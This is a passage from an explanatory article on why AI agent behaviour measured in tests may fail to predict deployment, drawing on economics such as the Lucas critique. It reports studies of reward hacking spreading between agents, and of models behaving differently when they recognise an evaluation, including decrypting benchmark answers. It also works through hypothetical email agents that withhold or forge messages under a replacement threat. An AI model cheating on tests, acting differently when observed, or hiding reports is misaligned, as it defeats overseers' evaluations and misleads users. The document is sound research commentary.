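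Interference also breaks two assumptions behind the local average treatment effect. Monotonicity fails because the subsidy leads some people to enter college and others to stay away. In a simulation of a much larger subsidy of $5,000, these groups were 2.5% and 0.3% of people. The assumption that the subsidy doesn't affect people whose schooling stays the same also fails. Excluding the extra taxes and the subsidy itself, lifetime earnings fell by about $7,700 for those who attended college with or without the subsidy, and rose by about $9,500 for those who never attended.

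A companion study, *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1999), suggests that even the direction of an effect can change when wages and interest rates adjust. In simulations of two tax reforms, a flat tax on earnings raised university attendance by 18.8% with both fixed, but by only 0.26% when they could adjust. A flat tax on consumption lowered attendance by 12.2% with both fixed, but raised it by 0.13% when they could adjust.

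These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that students foresee how wages will change. When the researchers assumed instead that students were short-sighted, the tuition subsidy's short-run effect was much closer to the partial-equilibrium estimate. The tenfold gap therefore suggests how large the error could be.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Falling graduate wages dampen the effect of a tuition subsidy, but among AI agents, interference can amplify an effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests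 and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were different agents running the same model, so the comparison shows how the model behaves in two situations, not how individual agents changed their behaviour.

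In the first team experiment, nobody planted any cheats, yet a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated without it. Testing single agents under their original instructions, which lacked the sentence, would have missed its effect.

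Agents who see a cheat may cheat more often partly because they are working on problems that are easier to cheat on. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the file. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Agents copied cheats written by agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 agents against 11 of 84). Similarly, resampled sentences had larger effects than handwritten ones in the blackmail experiments.

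Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### No single scale fits the results

The experiments vary the number of cheats, labels and warnings, so we can check whether multiplying odds or adding percentage points predicts their combined effects. For gpt-5.6-terra, the first accepted cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by 6.7. If the second and third each did the same, 98% of agents would cheat. Adding the first cheat's percentage-point increase three times would give 140%, which is impossible. The actual rate with three accepted cheats was 68%, and most of the increase came from the first.

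Warnings fit the log-odds scale much better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no teammate warned them, and 12 of 80 did after an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule. If a second warning reduced the odds by the same factor, about one agent in 80 would cheat. Two did, a difference well within chance. Subtracting the same number of percentage points a second time would predict a negative rate.

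In other cases, even 84 agents per condition are too few to show whether the effects add or the odds multiply. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 81 of 84 agents copied it. Removing the labels reduced this to 74, and removing the sentence about acceptance reduced it to 68. If both are removed, adding the effects predicts that 61 agents will copy the cheat, and multiplying the odds predicts about 45. In a later experiment with neither the labels nor the sentence, 54 did, about halfway between the two predictions.

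Vaid concludes that warnings work before the system accepts a cheat and largely fail afterwards. The percentages support this: after the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". But the warning still greatly reduced the odds of cheating after acceptance, multiplying them by 0.14, compared with an overall estimate of 0.04. A factor of 0.14 would lower a cheating rate of 50% to 12%, but it lowers a rate of 97% only to 82%. The percentages matter more to someone running the agents, because most agents still cheat after acceptance despite the warning. The odds are probably the better guide to how a warning would work in a team where cheating is less common.

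Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Agents that see a rejected cheat can still learn from it how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

### From one agent to a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

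Testing agents without neighbours would not have revealed this. In separate teams of 256 that saw an empty file, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, two or three of the 191 ordinary agents in a network would cheat, compared with about 57 at a rate of 30%.

It is more useful to measure how agents respond to their neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. If links are random and a share c of all neighbours cheat, the probability that an agent with six neighbours has at least one who cheats is 1 − (1 − c)⁶. With 11% cheating at the start, and allowing for the planted agents, these two rates predict that the share of cheaters will rise to about 20%, then 28%, then 34%. Vaid found that 34% cheated in networks with randomly arranged links, and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another.

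The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because the 44% and 2% come from the same networks. Vaid also assigned only the planted cheating neighbour at random. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in another experiment.

Outside experiments, it is also hard to tell whether an agent was influenced by others or was already inclined to act as it did. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make unproven theorems trivially true. The platform automatically put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. In another incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that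 agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the spread may look stronger than it was.

A rule for how agents respond to their neighbours may also hold only for the task on which researchers measured it. Vaid ran some of the networks on a second programming problem, again with one agent that cheated in every round. The other agents made 3,055 submissions and cheated in none of them.

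## Changes large enough to alter what the agent believes about its situation

Extending a slope and adding up separate effects both assume that the agent keeps following the same rule of behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption often fails for people, an argument economists call the Lucas critique. A relation estimated under one government policy can stop holding under another, because people change their rules of behaviour when the policy changes.

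### A correct slope and a wrong prediction

Suppose firms set their prices according to the growth in the money supply that they expect, so that only unexpected growth affects output:

output above normal = actual money growth − expected money growth

In a hypothetical economy, the money supply usually grows by 3% a year, and everybody expects this. In years when it happens to grow by 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who studies those years finds that each extra percentage point of money growth raises output by 1%, and predicts that growth of 13% would raise output by 10%. But if the central bank adopts 13% as its policy, firms come to expect it and raise their prices faster, and output returns to normal.

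The economist measured the slope correctly, and it stayed the same under the new policy, where 14% growth would raise output by 1%. The prediction failed because expected growth rose from 3% to 13%, which had never happened in the old data. Measuring the slope or the curvature more precisely would not have prevented the error.

### Modest interventions

Some economists concluded that they could no longer use estimated relations to evaluate policy at all. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) argues that these relations remain reliable for changes too ordinary to alter what people believe about the policy.

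In their model, the central bank follows one of two rules for money growth, and each rule is a regime. In the main example, money grows by about 3% a year on average in one regime and 13% in the other. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime 10. The public knows both rules but sees only how much money grows each month, so it has to infer the regime. It does this with Bayes' rule:

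new odds of high-growth regime = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this month's growth in the high-growth regime divided by its probability in the low-growth regime. The full calculation also allows for a small chance that the regime has just changed.

Extra money can then affect the economy in two ways. The direct effect is what happens if people's beliefs about the regime stay fixed. The expectations-formation effect is everything else, and it arises because people revise those beliefs and then behave differently. A linear model estimated within one regime predicts only the direct effect. To judge whether that is enough, Leeper and Zha calculate

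modesty statistic = direct effect ÷ standard deviation of direct effects in normal times

A value near 2 or above is a warning that people may conclude the regime has changed, because ordinary variation within the current regime would rarely produce so large an effect.

### Small persistent changes and large brief ones

Leeper and Zha simulated several monetary expansions, each starting with a public that was 98% confident in the low-growth regime. The table shows the size of each monthly push in standard deviations, and the effect on output after four years in standard deviations of the direct effect.

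| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Expectations-formation effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 in each of 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 | −0.05 |
| 1/3 in each of 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 | 0.98 |
| 8 in each of 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

Forty-eight pushes of 2/3 add up to the same total as four pushes of 8, but after four years the linear model is badly wrong only for the small pushes. For these, it predicts a large rise in output, but output hardly changes.

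With pushes of 2/3, each month's growth is only about 1.2 times as likely in the high-growth regime as in the low-growth one. But over two years these ratios multiply to more than 100, and the probability people assign to being in the low-growth regime falls from 98% to 4%. Pushes of 8 convince people almost at once that the regime has changed. When the pushes stop, though, money growth falls back faster than it would in the high-growth regime, and people return to their original belief. With these larger pushes, the linear model is therefore unreliable for the first few months but reliable over horizons of two years or more.

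The modesty statistic measures the size of the direct effect, not beliefs, so a low value does not guarantee that beliefs will not change. The statistic can raise false alarms. When Leeper and Zha moved the regimes closer together, with average growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the pushes of 2/3 still scored 3.32, but the expectations-formation effect was only −0.06. It can also miss problems, because it assumes people start out nearly certain of the current regime. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 2% belief in the other regime only to 6%, but raises a 40% belief to 67%. If people are already unsure, a change with a small direct effect can pass the test and still alter their behaviour.

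In the interview *Eric Leeper*, Haltom (2015) asked how far policymakers can depart from a rule before people change their beliefs about it. Leeper replied that economists do not know much about this.

### How weak cues add up

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that may be in a test. "Belief" here means whatever internal state makes a model act as if it were in a certain kind of situation, since a language model might not calculate odds explicitly.

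Suppose the email agent initially assigns a 1% probability (odds of 1:99) to its inbox being a test. An implausible company name that is 20 times as common in tests as in real offices raises the odds to 20:99, or 17%. A weaker cue that is 3 times as common in tests raises the probability only to 3%. But five independent cues of that strength multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 71%.

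| Weak cues present | Probability of a test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Suppose also that the agent withholds 5% of messages when it treats the inbox as real and none when it treats it as a test, and that it switches once a test seems more likely than not. No single cue, not even the implausible company name, changes how often it withholds messages, but five weak cues together stop the withholding. Researchers who tested the cues one at a time and added the effects would predict that the five together change nothing.

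This calculation holds only if the cues are independent. If one software template produces all five, so that they always occur together, they count as a single cue and raise the probability only to 3%.

### The argument for AI agents

The Lucas critique applies to a local explanation of an AI agent if four premises hold: the agent's behaviour depends on the situation it believes it is in, cues in its surroundings can change that belief, the small perturbations researchers use don't change it, and the situation they want to make predictions about does. The explanation could then be accurate in every experiment and still mispredict the agent's behaviour in that situation.

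Most of the relevant evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

### Whether behaviour depends on the belief

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five facts about the war could each be low or high, and every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The models then repeated the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

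The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and no model's average rose. It also changed how much each fact affected the ratings. The ratings covered a narrower range with the sentence, so the table gives effects relative to the spread of each model's ratings in each condition.

| Fact | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
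| Civilian casualties | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military casualties | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. A general shift towards lower ratings would not explain this change. Each combination appeared equally often, so a model that gave lower ratings but weighed the five facts as before would still respond most to the same fact, apart from random noise. For nine of the models, an explanation such as "this model mainly considers whether it would win" was accurate before Chupilkin added the eight-word sentence, but not after.

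It is less clear that a belief about being tested caused the change. The sentence mentions human values, which may have given the models a hint about what to consider, and Chupilkin did not test its parts separately. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, came closer to separating these explanations, using long tasks in which OpenAI's agents meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. An agent may therefore have separate regimes for "a test of honesty" and "a test of persistence", not just for "a test" and "real work".

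Two versions of a model can also differ in how sensitive they are to being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who had found that telling Fable 5.1 about a test changes its behaviour little could not have assumed the same of Fable 5.2.

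Researchers can also change what a model believes about its situation without adding any words. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, first trained a model to write type hints (labels that state what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in evaluations than in deployment. They then built a steering vector from the model before this training. Adding the vector during an evaluation made the trained model write code as it would in deployment. The researchers knew the deployment behaviour, so they could check the result against it.

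Nobody has that answer in advance for ordinary models, but the results mostly agree. According to *balancing rigor and utility*, a LessWrong post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one test, but the rate rose to 8% when researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector. Anthropic (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, as quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, likewise reports that removing the awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduces it.

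These results may instead arise because a vector that represents "this is a test" also carries some general caution, and removing that caution could increase misbehaviour whatever the model believes. A belief about being graded also does not always improve behaviour. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, pushing a model towards that idea made its answers less agreeable and more Machiavellian. The evidence supports the premise that beliefs about the situation affect behaviour, but it is not enough to predict whether behaviour will improve or worsen in a new case.

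### Which cues change the belief

Telling a model that it is deployed is not always enough to make it believe so. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were talking to real users still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. The style of the prompts could outweigh the explicit statement.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario. Lifelike company names and email signatures may therefore achieve little if no real office would give an assistant the task. Deleting instructions that direct the model's attention to its own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models.

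Recognising a test can also make new actions possible. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Data on how it searches the web when it does not recognise the benchmark would not have suggested this.

### Whether small perturbations leave the belief alone

Chupilkin's eight words show that even a small change to the text can shift the agent's regime. This is a particular problem for experiments that add a motive for misbehaviour, because the agent may take a dramatic motive as a sign that it is being tested.

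Suppose researchers tell the email agent that another system will replace it. When the agent treats the inbox as real, this threat raises its rate of withholding from 5% to 20%. When it treats the inbox as a test, the rate is 1% with or without the threat. But the threat also makes the agent more suspicious, so that it treats the inbox as a test in 60% of runs instead of 10%. The overall rates are then

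without the threat: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%

with the threat: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1% = 8.6%

The researchers would measure an effect of 4 points. If the threat had not made the agent more suspicious, the rate would have risen to 18.1%, a direct effect of 13.5 points. The added suspicion cancels 9.5 of those points. In an office where the agent never doubts that its work is real, the threat would add 15 points, nearly four times the measured effect.

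A modesty check for AI agents would measure the agent's belief about its situation before and after each perturbation. Unlike economists, AI researchers can look inside the agent, but they cannot yet measure this belief reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares two ways of measuring it in six open models. The first finds a direction in the activations that separates prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator, and uses that direction to score other prompts. The second has another model judge whether each response shows awareness of a test.

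Given one real user's message and one benchmark question, the activation score at each model's best layer could tell which was which more than 70% of the time. Some of this success may come from differences in subject and style, because people seldom ask a chatbot the kind of question found in a benchmark. The judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as random directions gave in most of the models. Even so, steering four of the models along the direction could make them talk more about being tested. A perturbation could therefore appear small on one measure and large on the other.

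Companies have begun to publish readings of this kind for their own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge using interpretability tools concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. These figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema points out, and researchers need that information to extrapolate.

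### Whether the target situation changes the belief

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable decisions in production. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. This fits the view that models act on a mistaken belief about the test, although the production decisions were not identical to those in the evaluations and may have been easier. The result also counts against the assumption that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

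An agent's beliefs about its situation may at first differ little between a test and deployment. Models often suspected a test even when their instructions said they were talking to real users, and if deployed models do the same, they could behave much as they do in evaluations. But evidence accumulates during a long deployment. Suppose the email agent starts out thinking a test and a real inbox equally likely, and each message it reads is 1.05 times as likely in a real inbox as in a test. After 20 messages, it puts the probability that the inbox is real at 73%, and after 100 messages, at more than 99%. A test of 20 messages would end before the agent became that confident. Small persistent cues can thus shift an agent's beliefs, as small persistent pushes shift the public's beliefs in Leeper and Zha's model.

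*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. The limit depends on how much information the internal states that drive the agent's decisions contain about which situation it is in. An agent without this information cannot act on it, but an agent that can tell the two situations apart may still behave the same in both.

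Santos-Grueiro also trained models to discard the information. In some cases, bad behaviour that depended on the regime disappeared along with the internal signal. In others, including models with a planted trigger for writing insecure code, the behaviour disappeared while the signal remained readable. A readable signal is therefore a reason to check whether behaviour differs between regimes, but not evidence that it does.

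### Predicting behaviour under a new rule

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) proves that, despite the Lucas critique, people's responses to departures from an old policy rule can be enough to predict their behaviour under a new one. Economists can make this prediction without knowing how people make decisions, provided that two conditions hold. First, people's responses must be linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effects. Second, the policy must affect people only through the path they expect for its instrument, such as the interest rate. It must not matter to them whether a rule or a series of exceptions produces that path.

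Under these conditions, economists can imitate a new rule with departures from the old one, as long as people learn about all the departures at the start. To do this, economists need to know the effects of an unexpected change in the interest rate today and of announcements today about later changes. They then choose the mix of immediate and announced changes that makes the rate follow the path it would take under the new rule.

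*Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) gives a small example. Rising costs push up inflation for two periods, and the central bank normally responds by raising the interest rate. Economists want to know what would happen if the bank held the rate fixed.

| | Rate, period 1 | Rate, period 2 | Inflation, period 1 | Inflation, period 2 |
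|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising costs under the old rule | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Unexpected cut in period 1 | −1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Cut in period 2, announced in period 1 | 0.27 | −0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The two cuts exactly cancel the usual rise in the interest rate and produce the same inflation as the full model gives for a fixed rate. This match depends on the bank announcing the cuts. If it instead made an unexpected cut in each period, inflation in period 1 would be only 1.47, because people would still expect the usual rise in period 2.

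Fujiwara and Pagan accept the theorem but doubt that economists can use it. The example has three kinds of shock (to costs, to the current rate and to announced future rates), but the data cover only inflation and the interest rate. Two series are not enough to recover the responses to three shocks without further assumptions. When Fujiwara and Pagan estimated the policy responses with a standard statistical method, predicted inflation was about 0.30 in both periods.

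They also considered a case where policy works through another channel, with an unexpected change in the rate affecting inflation directly one period later, perhaps through public confidence. Even with perfect knowledge of every response, McKay and Wolf's calculation would then predict that inflation falls by 6.5 and 7.6, when it would still rise by 1.99 and 1.00.

### Whether any agent meets the conditions

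The shortage of data is much less serious for AI researchers, because they make the perturbations themselves and do not have to work out from records which shock occurred. For the email agent, the instrument might be the chance that a person reviews its work. Researchers could measure how the agent responds to an unexpected review today and to an announcement that there will be one tomorrow, then combine the two measurements to predict its behaviour under a new review schedule.

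The condition on beliefs is harder to meet. McKay and Wolf state that their result fails when people have to infer hidden information from the policy itself, and an agent that looks for signs of a test is making this kind of inference. If an unusual review schedule makes the email agent suspect an experiment, the schedule affects its behaviour through a second channel. The direct effect on inflation is a similar second channel in Fujiwara and Pagan's example.

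Linearity is also doubtful, because even an agent whose behaviour changed in exact proportion to its belief would not respond linearly to cues. In the example with weak cues, the first cue raises the agent's probability that it is being tested by 2 percentage points, and the fifth raises it by 26. McKay and Wolf say that their method suits changes in how a central bank responds to ordinary fluctuations better than changes that move the whole economy to a new long-run state, such as a new inflation target. Giving an agent real authority with nobody checking its work is more like the second kind of change.

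An agent would come closest to meeting the conditions if it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in the constitution it uses to train Claude. Testing for it requires deliberately varying whether the agent suspects a test. Chupilkin recommends that evaluators systematically vary what they disclose about a test, and they could also vary steering and the length of the run. If a threat had the same effect on the email agent in all these versions, researchers would have some reason to expect that effect in a real office. If the effect changed, they would need to measure it in runs where the agent treats the inbox as real, because Leeper and Zha's method requires data from a single regime.

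## Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

Even an agent whose regime never changes can fail too rarely for a test to show it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. Developers therefore need a way to forecast such rare behaviour from the behaviour they can observe in tests.

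### Average effects and tail effects

Most effects measured so far are averages over many inputs. The tail of a behaviour consists of the few inputs on which it is most likely, and a change can move the average and the tail in opposite directions.

Suppose the email agent withholds every type of message in 2% of runs. The company then tells it to withhold a message only if the message would cause alarm. The rate falls to 1% for ordinary messages but rises to 60% for reports of dangerous faults, which make up one message in 1,000. The average rate is now 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 1.06%. The company would see withholding fall by almost half, even though the agent had become 30 times as likely to withhold a fault report. The odds ratio is about 0.5 for all messages and about 74 for fault reports.

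Small changes in wording can also move a query into the tail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a probability of 0.00000013 that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 0.28. If the other 24 rewordings were as safe as the original, the average probability over all 25 would be about 0.01, nearly all of it from that one rewording.

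### From test queries to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict rare behaviours from a small test. The method starts with the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by generating many responses to the query, or calculate the probability of one particular response from the model's outputs. Two queries that look safe after a single response may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the method uses that difference.

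The next step converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, they estimate S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher, and they fit a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

To forecast the top query in a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

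ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Finally, they convert this score back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. In one of them, the Gumbel shape, log S is approximately linear in the score at high enough scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this shape.

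Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, from −4 to −3. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in rarity. The exponent is therefore −2.25 for the top 1-in-10,000 query and about −1.69 for the top 1-in-100,000, which gives a probability of about 2%. Multiplying the probability by ten at each step instead would give 10% for that last query and an impossible 1,000% two steps later.

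The slope of the line can matter more than its height. The table compares this agent with a second version whose probabilities start higher but grow more slowly.

| Rarity of the query | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.37% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | 0.65% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 1.1% |

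In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the first version's worst query is about three times as likely to cause a failure as the second version's, even though the first version looks safer in a test of 1,000.

The same line also answers other questions. In the first version, about one query in 6.6 million should have an elicitation probability above 10%. Researchers can calculate the aggregate risk too, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response:

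1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is 63%.

### Tests on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence of instructions, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would produce the behaviour.

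The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores (a log-normal fit), was too low in 72% of cases. In the simpler method, ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail, so its results are direct evidence that typical behaviour is a poor guide to extreme behaviour. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the straight line and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the normal curve.

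The average error in forecasting the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 points for forecasts using the normal curve.

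All these forecasts cover deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A day of ChatGPT's traffic is 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-query test.

### When the rare cases have a different cause

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their tests meet this condition because the same generator produced both sets of queries. Real users may change their requests over time, and attackers adapt to the model.

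Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a slight difference between the test and deployment distributions can ruin a forecast. The tails of the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart at a large enough deployment, however similar the distributions are by standard measures. For example, a beta test could match later use in all but one request in a million and still provide no information about the worst request in a billion.

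A forecast can also fail when the test and the deployment have the same distribution. Suppose one message in 20,000 reports a dangerous fault, and the email agent forges a reply to such reports 30% of the time. On all other messages, the probability of forgery follows the straight line in the worked example. A random test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing no fault report. In that case, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 message is about 2%, but the true figure is 30%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one fault report, the company would need to test about 60,000 messages.

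Schwarzer and Niekum call this source of error occupancy, and it always makes the forecast too low. They distinguish it from two other sources, noise and curvature. Noise in the highest test scores tends to make a forecast based on ten scores too high, which fits the finding that Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

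Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They defined the risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example from the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. These results don't show how much of the error came from a rare type of prompt and how much from curvature.

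### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If common inputs carry no information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group representing the test and a large group representing deployment. They use the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

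Making a model more predictable is different from making it safer. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast can be as wrong as before. A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum block the part of each update that would raise a risk score.

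In one of these experiments, a language model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks that an algorithm has optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank nearly eightfold. Training only to lower the risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

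The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training for predictability divided the squared error by 14, and ordinary training for a higher score divided it by 15. With an extra correction learned from past forecasts, the factors rose to 52 and 26. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model divided the squared error by 3.2.

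The training data in these experiments contained the same rare types of input as the final tests. A company that already had examples of dangerous fault reports could use the method to make the agent's behaviour on them match the forecast. The experiments give no reason to expect the same for a type of message missing from the training data.

### Making rare outputs common enough to count

Researchers can sometimes measure a rare probability instead of forecasting it by extrapolating from the data. But estimating a probability p to within about 10% by plain repetition takes roughly 100/p runs, so a one-in-a-billion event needs about 100 billion runs.

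Importance sampling reduces this number by generating responses from an altered model q that misbehaves more often than the original model p. Each response y then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of [p(y)/q(y)] × [1 if y shows the behaviour, 0 if not]

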